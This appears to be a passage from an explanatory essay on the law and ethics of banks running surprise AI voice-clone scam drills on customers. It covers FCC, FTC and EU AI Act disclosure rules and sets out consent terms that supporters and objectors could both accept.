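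The same law already limited what researchers could do with recorded voices, which was one reason Tu and colleagues called work phones at their own university rather than the general public.

But consent may not be enough. JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains that the law makes an exception for emergencies, but a pretend emergency would hardly count. FCC rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by stating who is responsible for the call. A call that opens with "Grandma, it's me" seems to break that rule even if the grandmother has agreed in writing. To make such calls, a bank would need the FCC to grant an exception or confirm that advance agreement is enough.

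Customers can also withdraw their consent. Under a rule that the FCC has delayed until 31 January 2027, a request to stop one kind of automated message would also apply to the same caller's automated calls and texts on unrelated matters. Unless the FCC changes the rule, a customer who opts out of the tests might also stop getting her bank's automated reminders, and the bank should warn her of this.

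These rules apply to the artificial voice and not to the deception, so a human actor could read the same script without breaking them, though the woman would be just as frightened.

An arrest call often involves a second character, such as a police officer or a lawyer. Pretending to be a federal officer and acting in that role is a federal crime. An FTC rule that took effect in April 2024 also bars people from posing as a government agency or a business, with no exception for training. The FTC has no authority over banks, which other agencies supervise, but it could act against a company that ran the calls for a bank. It has also proposed rules against impersonating individuals. In March 2026, de Looper's *Can AI help stop “Wangiri” and voice spoofing?* still described the FTC's measure against voice cloning as a proposal.

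In the European Union, the disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of AI systems that talk to people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, which can include a cloned voice, must disclose that it is artificial. Both disclosures must come by the time the person first interacts with the system or hears the voice. A 2026 amendment gave the makers of existing systems extra time to add machine-readable marks to AI output, but did not postpone these two duties.

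A bank might argue that it met the deadline by telling the woman in March that an AI system would ring her at some point, since "at the latest" allows earlier notice. A regulator could reply that the notice is useless if she doesn't know during the call that she is talking to an AI, and the wording leaves room for both views. Article 50 has an exception for systems that the law authorises for preventing or detecting crime, but a bank can't give itself that authority. An announced exercise avoids these difficulties, because the woman knows from the start who is calling and that the voice is AI-generated.

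### Terms that each side could accept

People who object to the deception could accept surprise calls to someone who has asked for them. If a bank customer has chosen which stories the bank may use and over what period, she has authorised the calls. The objectors would also want the bank to remind her regularly that she agreed to them, debrief everyone who answers, ask how they are a day and a month later, and stop calling anyone who is still upset. Regulators would have to confirm that the calls are legal.

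People who favour surprise calls would have to give up testing anyone who has not agreed. A bank would lose little, since it could still keep the date secret and put customers under pressure. Supporters of surprise calls would also have to accept a randomised comparison with announced practice, and drop the surprise if it doesn't prevent enough additional losses to justify the fright. Researchers who want to know how the whole population behaves would lose more, but they could still ask an IRB to approve mild tests without consent, such as a call about a parcel, with a debrief for everyone who answers.

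The two sides would probably still disagree about a simulated call that clones a grandson's voice. A defender could say that a healthy woman who wants the hardest possible test should be able to have it, and that refusing her is paternalistic. An opponent could reply that few people can know in advance how such a call will feel, and that she can't stop it once it starts. Until a trial shows that milder calls leave people unprepared for this scam, the opponent has the better case. If she wants to know how convincing a cloned voice can be, the bank can play her a copy of her grandson's while he sits beside her.
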